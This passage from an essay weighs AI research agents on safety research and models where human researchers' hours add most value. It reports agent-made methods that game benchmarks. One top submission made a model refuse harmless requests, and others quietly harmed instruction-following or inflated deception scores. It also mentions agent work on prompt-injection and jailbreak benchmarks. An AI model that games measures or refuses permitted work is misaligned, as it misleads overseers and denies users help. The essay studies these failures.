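The agents could handle the practical side of research. They repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Before the test, Kirgis and colleagues asked their collaborators for predictions, and nine of the 11 who answered this question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the agents solved the technical problems they met, except for one known bug in the software around the model, which a person had to repair.

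The original authors were also impressed by the agents' literature reviews, and said the agents' early hypotheses resembled the ones people had started with. But the agents' finished papers cited fewer works than the human papers did, 16 compared with 52 in one case and 36 compared with 69 in the other.

The agents went wrong when deciding which ideas deserved more time. The agent studying personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The other considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, after small tests on data with artificial changes. It had 110 hours left, but instead of starting again, it wrote a paper arguing that signals from inside the model offered no advantage for detecting such changes. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

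Critiques were easy to get, but the agents made poor use of them. They sent their drafts to several AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The reviews also contained many smaller complaints, and the agents gave all of the objections similar weight. They usually responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, even when the real problem was the choice of data. David Africa, who graded the paper on personas, observed that the agent's hypotheses became less interesting each time it discarded one. Ordinary human researchers add caveats to weak papers too, but with most of a week left they might also have tried something else.

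A second test, using GPT-5.6 Sol on the question about tables, had most of the same problems, but this agent found a real dataset to work with, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied mostly on artificial changes. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, while the Opus agents had left more than half of theirs unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own approach to the same question, so they may have been harsher than usual. Some of the team have said publicly that runaway AI self-improvement is unlikely any time soon, which they disclose as a possible bias. But an outside reviewer would probably still have rejected papers with hand-picked data and conclusions that didn't follow from it. Stronger models have come out since, so the result shows what agents could do in mid-2026 but is a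 poor guide to what they will be able to do in 2027.

Both studies used Opus 4.8, so most of the difference between the results must come from the tasks and the systems around the model. For the AARs, people had already decided what counted as success and turned it into a score. The agents in the NeurIPS test had to work out for themselves what evidence they needed to answer the question, and whether they had enough of it.

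### The experimental work that people still have to do

People chose the question in both studies. Chen and colleagues picked failures that already had public benchmarks, and they point out that new or rare failures have none, so agents have no score to improve. A researcher who discovers a new way for models to go wrong, and shows that it matters, gives agents something to work on. Neither study asked agents to choose the question, so neither shows that they are bad at it. The closest evidence comes from the NeurIPS test, where agents choosing among their own hypotheses began with sensible ones but gave up on the most ambitious too soon.

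The next job is to build a measure that agents can safely try to improve. A team of AARs worked on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material a model is processing. With only one benchmark to improve, the team closed 71% of the gap on it. On two related benchmarks the team hadn't seen, the same method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other. Three teams worked on jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark, and their best methods made almost no difference on average on the benchmarks they hadn't seen.

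A second or third benchmark can therefore be worth more than a much longer search. Someone also has to check that each benchmark measures what its name suggests. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 questions and 25 model answers by hand before accepting a benchmark. Models can do part of this work. In the automated conversations, a model already invents the scenarios and grades the behaviour, but a person decided which behaviour the scenarios should provoke and how the grader should score it.

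Even a carefully built measure can give a high score to a bad result. In a week-long run on a larger model, AARs tried to reduce ten kinds of unsafe behaviour at once. The highest-scoring submission got 48 points, compared with 21.6 for the eventual winner, but it had also made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests. It would have won if Chen and colleagues had not expected this problem and added a check for it in advance.

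Chen and colleagues' check on general abilities is weaker. It rejects a method only if a model's score falls by more than roughly 11 to 13 points, because smaller drops could be due to chance. On a test of how precisely models follow instructions, the score fell for all ten winning methods, and for five of them it fell by between 9.5 and 12 points. All ten passed the check. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, all ten would fall about once in 1,000 times. The true odds are less extreme, because some of the methods started from the same model. Still, the pattern suggests that the methods do some harm that is too small for the check to detect in a single method. Chen and colleagues report the falls in an appendix, but an AAR had no reason to address them once its method had passed.

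Raising a model's benchmark score may also stop making it safer after a point. For deception, the team compared methods from different parts of the leaderboard in the automated conversations, where a lower score is safer. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. The difference between the last two is within the margin of error, and the team tested only four methods for each of two failures. But if the pattern holds, much of the agents' later effort improved the benchmark score and did little for the model's honesty.

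A current model might well spot each of these problems if someone gave it the full results and asked what was wrong. A researcher could then check every problem the model listed. But a short list wouldn't show that the measure was sound, and somebody would still have to decide whether to trust the measure.

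## Where a human researcher's hour is worth most

A researcher who spends an afternoon checking an agent's benchmark could have spent it on a critique or a survey. Economists usually approach such choices through comparative advantage, which assigns each task to whoever gives up the least other work by doing it. Suppose a researcher can write one survey or two critiques in a month, while a fixed budget for AI buys 100 surveys or 50 critiques. The AI produces far more of both, but it should write the surveys, because each one takes the place of only half a critique, while a survey by the researcher takes the place of two. If the researcher writes two critiques instead of a survey, and the AI replaces that survey by producing half a critique less, readers have as many surveys as before and one and a half more critiques.

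80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* limits comparative-advantage reasoning to people who coordinate closely to fill a limited number of positions. In its example, Carlie would produce 2 units of value in research and 7 in outreach, and Dave would produce 1 and 4. If outreach can use them both, both should do it. If each job has only one useful place, Dave should do research even though he is better at outreach, because 1 + 7 is more than 4 + 2. But if Dave will do outreach regardless, Carlie should do research. Researchers are often in Carlie's position in this last case, because people will keep generating surveys with AI no matter what any one researcher decides. A researcher can then take those surveys as given and ask what they would add to them. An EA Forum post, *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you’re best at*,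 claims that the theory of comparative advantage misleads people more often than it helps them.

Comparative advantage also gives little guidance when machine work is nearly free. In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith argues that people could keep good jobs however capable AI gets, if something such as a shortage of computing power limits the amount of AI but doesn't limit people. He adds in a reply to a commenter that cheaper AI doesn't mean a lower opportunity cost, since a busy chip still has to stop one job to do another. Am I Stronger Yet's *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* answers that the theory relies on simplifying assumptions that fail when AI is strong enough.

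Someone who wants to understand a paper can get both a machine-written survey and a machine-written review for under two dollars, so the researcher's two critiques are useful only if they contain something the machine-written review doesn't. This holds even if Smith is right about the whole economy.

The theory can also give the wrong answer if readers can't trust the machine's work. Suppose only ten of the 100 surveys are good enough to use, compared with 45 of the 50 critiques. In the time the machine takes to produce one usable survey, it could produce four and a half usable critiques, so the researcher should write the surveys after all. Even this calculation overstates the machine's usefulness if nobody can tell which ten surveys are good.

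Checking can also change who should do a task. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps. If AI does several steps in a row, a person checks only the final result, so giving AI one more step adds no extra checking. Suppose AI takes notes on papers, a researcher sorts the papers into groups, and AI drafts a survey. The researcher is better than AI at sorting, but has to spend three hours checking the notes, two hours sorting and five hours checking the draft, for a total of ten. If AI does the sorting too, only the five-hour check remains. Even if 30% of drafts fail the check and AI has to start again, the average is 5 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 7.1 hours, so the researcher should leave the sorting to AI.

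Demirer and colleagues find that AI tends to take over neighbouring steps in real jobs and business processes. Literature surveys fit their model less well, because a reviewer who checks only the final draft can easily fail to notice that an important paper is missing. To catch omissions, the reviewer has to check the search itself, which takes up much of the time AI saved.

### Value per hour

A simple formula avoids some of these problems by starting from what readers would have without the researcher:

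*v* = *W*(*q*ₕ − *q*ₘ) ÷ *h*.

Here *W* is the value to readers of perfect work on the question. Quality runs from 0 to 1, with *q*ₕ for work the researcher does using whatever tools they like and *q*ₘ for what readers get from AI alone. The researcher spends *h* hours, so *v* is the value they add per hour. 80,000 Hours suggests a similar rule for choosing a job, based on where the gap between your value and the next-best person's is largest. If a colleague is already writing the same survey, *q*ₘ should be the quality of what readers would get from AI and that survey together.

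The table applies the formula to an invented case.

| Task | *W* | *q*ₕ | *q*ₘ | Hours | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, before AI tools | 200 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 100 | 1.2 |
| Critique, before AI tools | 150 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 60 | 1.5 |
| Experiment, before AI tools | 200 | 0.60 | 0 | 120 | 1.0 |
| Survey, with AI tools | 200 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 40 | 1.0 |
| Critique, with AI tools | 150 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 50 | 1.5 |
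| Experiment, with AI tools | 200 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 50 | 1.6 |

The researcher's margin on the survey, *q*ₕ − *q*ₘ, fell by two thirds, from 0.6 to 0.2. But the value per hour fell by only a sixth, because the tools also cut the researcher's time from 100 hours to 40. People who see a model write a decent survey can easily forget that the researcher has the model too. An hour on a task loses value only if the margin shrinks proportionally more than the time the task takes.

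Experiments move from last place to first, but only just. If agents working alone reached a quality of 0.6 instead of 0.4, the value of an hour on experiments would fall to

200 × (0.8 − 0.6) ÷ 50 = 0.8,

and experiments would be last again. They fall behind critique as soon as the machine baseline passes 0.425. This assumes that better agents don't also improve the researcher's own experiments. If they raised *q*ₕ to 0.9, the value would be 1.2, which is still less than critique. Nobody can measure the quality of research finely enough to rely on such small differences. The ranking depends heavily on the machine baseline, and an hour spent trying current tools on the actual question is probably a better guide to that baseline than last year's benchmark.

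The formula also averages over a whole project, which can hide a good use of a few hours. Suppose an expert spends five hours correcting the worst mistakes in a machine-written survey and raises its quality from 0.65 to 0.75. Those hours are worth 200 × 0.1 ÷ 5 = 4 each, more than anything in the table. The other 35 hours, which raise the quality from 0.75 to 0.85, are worth only about 0.57 each, so the expert should fix the worst mistakes and then move on.

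A researcher's involvement can make the result worse. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who treat the AI's information as independent of their own when the two overlap. For example, a critic might remember a rebuttal from LessWrong, ask an AI that saw the same rebuttal in training, and take its agreement as a second opinion. Once the AI is capable enough, it does better alone than with such a person's help. If the overlap is severe, this happens as soon as the AI is better than the unaided person. In the same model, people who correctly allow for the overlap always improve the result.

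### When checking is the bottleneck

The formula treats each task separately, but the slowest stage limits how fast research can go. Suppose a finding takes ten hours to produce and ten to check. If AI makes production ten times faster, the total falls from 20 hours to 11, and even instant production would leave ten hours of checking.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply similar arithmetic to research that makes AI more capable. Improving the part AI is good at helps less and less, and progress stalls unless AI also speeds up the bottleneck. Like Carlsmith, they expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. They aren't writing about safety research, but the arithmetic applies to any work that needs both parts.

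A backlog builds up if people can't check results as fast as AI produces them. In an example from *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), software can handle a fifth of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, so the share they can check is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

If the number of results then doubles and people have no extra time to check them, the share checked falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. The number of unchecked results rises from 40 out of 100 to 120 out of 200. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that economic pressure will lead people to use the unchecked output instead of slowing down.

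Producing more research could even reduce the amount of verified knowledge. In *The Verification Bottleneck*, Achim (2026) models a journal whose editor can see how ambitious a paper is but not how good its author is. When research is hard to produce, weaker researchers struggle to imitate ambitious work. As it gets easier, the editor needs more and more reviewer time to tell good researchers from weaker ones. Reviewers then volunteer less time because their time achieves less. Past some point, verified knowledge stops growing and may shrink, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. Easier production would never do this harm if the editor could see quality directly. The result is theoretical and relies on Achim's assumptions about what motivates reviewers, but it is a good argument for work that helps people recognise good research.

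A researcher who counts only their own hours can overlook the time other people spend checking the work. If checking the experiment in the table takes ten hours, the total rises to 60 hours and the experiment's value per hour drops from 1.6 to 1.33. Critiques need checking too, but one that points to a specific fault may take only an hour to check, which leaves its value per hour at about 1.47.

When AI improves one part of a project, human work on the other parts can become more valuable. The economist Joshua Gans explains in EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* that a weak link reduces the value of everything else. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) therefore multiplies the qualities of a worker's tasks. Suppose a project's survey, experiment and critique each have a quality of 0.6, which gives 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Raising the critique to 0.7 adds 0.036. If AI first raises the other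 two to 0.9, the same improvement adds 0.081, more than twice as much. The person also has more time for the critique because AI has taken over the other tasks.

Even if checking is the bottleneck, it may not remain a human job. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) starts from the same shortage of human time and concludes that AI should do much more of the checking, for instance by running a paper's code and repeating its experiments with different random starting points. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) predicts that software companies will automate low-risk checks and save people's attention for high-risk ones.

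Some people who judge research already say that AI saves them time. Kim and colleagues surveyed 73 area chairs at ICML 2026, who oversee the reviewers. Of these, 72.6% said language models had reduced the time they spent, and 68.5% said their summaries of the reviews had improved, though nobody checked these impressions. Some of the time saved also goes to checking the AI's work. In a survey Achim cites, 46% of scientists who save time with AI spend over a quarter of that time checking what it produced.

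### Experiments

Experiments produce facts that no search tool could have found, and they now take much less of a researcher's time. Agents can write the code and deal with broken machines, so one person can test far more ideas. An experiment that used to take a month may take a week, and the researcher can spend more of that week thinking about what the result means.

Agents are also getting better at running experiments without a person. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary of the reports that AI companies publish with new models, models generally beat people who have eight to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging. If models keep improving, human work on experiments with a fixed score, like those the AARs ran, will be the first to lose its remaining value.

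Choosing which experiment to run may hold its value longer. Cunningham and colleagues mention a lack of "taste", a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, as one reason AI research could still need human labour. But they report an Anthropic test in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. The test covered AI research in general, and Anthropic was assessing its own model. Still, planning a career around models never developing taste would be risky.

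Experiments are the safest use of time for a researcher who has access that agents don't, such as to an unreleased model, an organisation that lets the researcher watch how its staff use AI, or people willing to take part in a study. An agent could still analyse the data afterwards.

### Criticism

The shortage of checking raises the value of critique more than that of other work, especially when the critique comes early. Suppose a colleague plans an experiment that will take 50 hours. A critic who spends two hours on the plan has a one in five chance of finding a flaw that would make the experiment useless. On average, that saves ten hours of work, or five for every hour of criticism. If a model would find the flaw in half of those cases anyway, the critic still saves two and a half hours for every hour of criticism. These numbers are invented, but most researchers can remember an experiment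 that someone could have persuaded them not to run.

A published critique doesn't save the original researcher's time, but it can stop other people who read it from building on a bad result.

Routine checking by humans will probably lose its value first, since authors can have a model do it before they publish. Judging which objections are serious is harder to automate, and for now readers still benefit from someone who can point to the one or two that matter. But the steady rise in the Conceptual Reasoning Index suggests that human critics may not keep this advantage. If models become better than experts at both finding and judging errors, human critics will be useful mainly for what they know from outside the paper.

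### Surveys that make a judgment

A good survey can help more people than most critiques, since a critique is mainly useful to those who care about one piece of work. If a survey persuades ten newcomers to leave a stalled line of research, and each would otherwise have spent two months on it, the survey saves 20 months of work. It has to say that the research has stalled, because a list of 60 papers with a neutral sentence about each would leave newcomers to find that out for themselves.

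*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) gives some evidence that people are still needed for this. It followed the steps of a literature review and compared the results with a published review of 102 articles on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that brings hot air and storms to north-west Europe. In the research team's own judgment, the tools helped with parts of the work but lacked the insight of an experienced researcher, though one review about the weather is a small test. In the blinded comparison of surveys described earlier, readers preferred DeepSurvey to human authors for depth every time, so readers can't count on human authors to provide that insight.

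An expert writing a survey can have a model write the descriptive parts, fill in any omissions they notice, and spend the rest of their time on two or three pages about what they believe and why. In those pages, the expert may disagree with how most models would organise the field, and can include things that researchers have told them but never written down.

As models improve, human-written surveys will lose these advantages at different speeds. The descriptive parts already have little advantage left for readers who need only a rough overview. A future model might also judge soundly which research has stalled, and could tailor that judgment to each reader. An expert's private knowledge and trusted signature would remain useful for longer, but the expert could provide both in a short note attached to a machine-written survey instead of spending 100 hours writing one.

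### Ratings and benchmarks

Rating critiques can improve judgments about work the rater will never see. Cooper and colleagues argue that once models match experts at work that reduces the risks from AI, they could do far more of it than people do unaided. Whether people deal with those risks in time could therefore depend largely on how early models reach that level relative to when they gain dangerous abilities. If so, an hour spent bringing that automation forward could be worth far more than an hour spent doing the safety work by hand.

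Ratings also have smaller and more certain benefits. If 60 hours of expert ratings produced a judge that cut GiveWell's sorting time from 75 minutes a batch to 45, the time saved would equal the time spent on the ratings after 120 batches. The same ratings can help measure how well models both write and judge critiques. Cooper and colleagues show a model three rated critiques of a text and ask it to rate a fourth, written by another model. They report that its ratings are fairly accurate.

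Models can't easily replace people in providing the judgments used to test models, because the purpose is to find out whether models agree with careful human judges. A model that supplied the answer key or checked the benchmark would be grading its own work. Achim's results also support having people do this work, because more informative early screening lets the editor verify more knowledge with the same reviewers.

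But ratings lose value once models match the raters, which could start to happen on LMCA in 2027. Benchmark builders could also face competition from AI, which Cunningham and colleagues suggest could help design the environments in which companies train future models. Ratings and benchmarks also risk making models more capable in ways that don't help safety, which a critique of a single paper is unlikely to do.

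How long these uses of time stay valuable depends on how fast models improve. Cunningham and colleagues estimate what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power. By their rough figures, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff estimated in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. That estimate is probably too high, and it still works out to only about 9% for each of the 16 points Claude gained after February 2025. Two of the economists nevertheless wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

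A project that readers can use within a few months is a safer choice than one that takes two years, because models may catch up before the longer project is finished. This is a particular risk for long surveys and less of one for ratings, which are most useful before models have learned the skill.

### What a review teaches its author

*Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) points out that a review serves its author as well as its readers, because the author's understanding grows with every paper they read. It adds that someone without this knowledge can't guide a model well enough to get a good review. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* calls outsourcing parts of the process "a huge disservice" to doctoral students and researchers. In *Facets, Taxonomies, and Syntheses* (2025), a study of people using AI to organise papers, one participant said that building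 comparison tables by hand can deepen a researcher's engagement with the literature and reveal interesting connections.

In *Why use of new AI enhanced tools that help with literature review*, Tay compares giving AI literature review tools to new undergraduates with giving calculators to children who haven't learned arithmetic. At work he shows the tools only to people with some research experience, who are more likely to know a good review from a bad one and usually know at least one subject well enough to test the tool on it. He is less sure about agents that search repeatedly, because even beginners can get very good results from them and may then never learn to do a review themselves.

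These opinions and impressions don't show how much anyone learned. Someone who edits a machine's draft might learn just as much if they use the time saved to read more papers. People also learn from running experiments and writing critiques, so learning counts in favor of writing a survey only to the extent that it teaches more than those would.

The formula can include learning by adding an amount *L* to the value for readers:

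*v* = (*W*(*q*ₕ − *q*ₘ) + *L*) ÷ *h*.

In the invented case with AI tools, the survey was worth 1.0 units an hour and the experiment 1.6. Over 40 hours, the survey would be worth as much as the experiment if its author learned 24 units' worth more from writing it than from running experiments. That is more than half of the 40 units its readers gain. Learning that much more is plausible for a doctoral student who is new to a field and will use the knowledge for years, but much less likely for someone who already knows most of the papers.

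The author's learning also affects how much checking people can do later, because students become reviewers. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, notes that early-career employment has been falling in jobs more exposed to AI, although he calls the overall evidence on AI and work mixed. If research organisations also give beginners' work to machines, they may have fewer people in ten years who can tell when a machine's review is wrong.

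A student could avoid this and still use the tools by reading the ten most important papers in full and writing their own account of how they fit together before looking at the model's. The student could then use the model to find papers they missed and places where the two accounts disagree, and check the papers to see which account is right.
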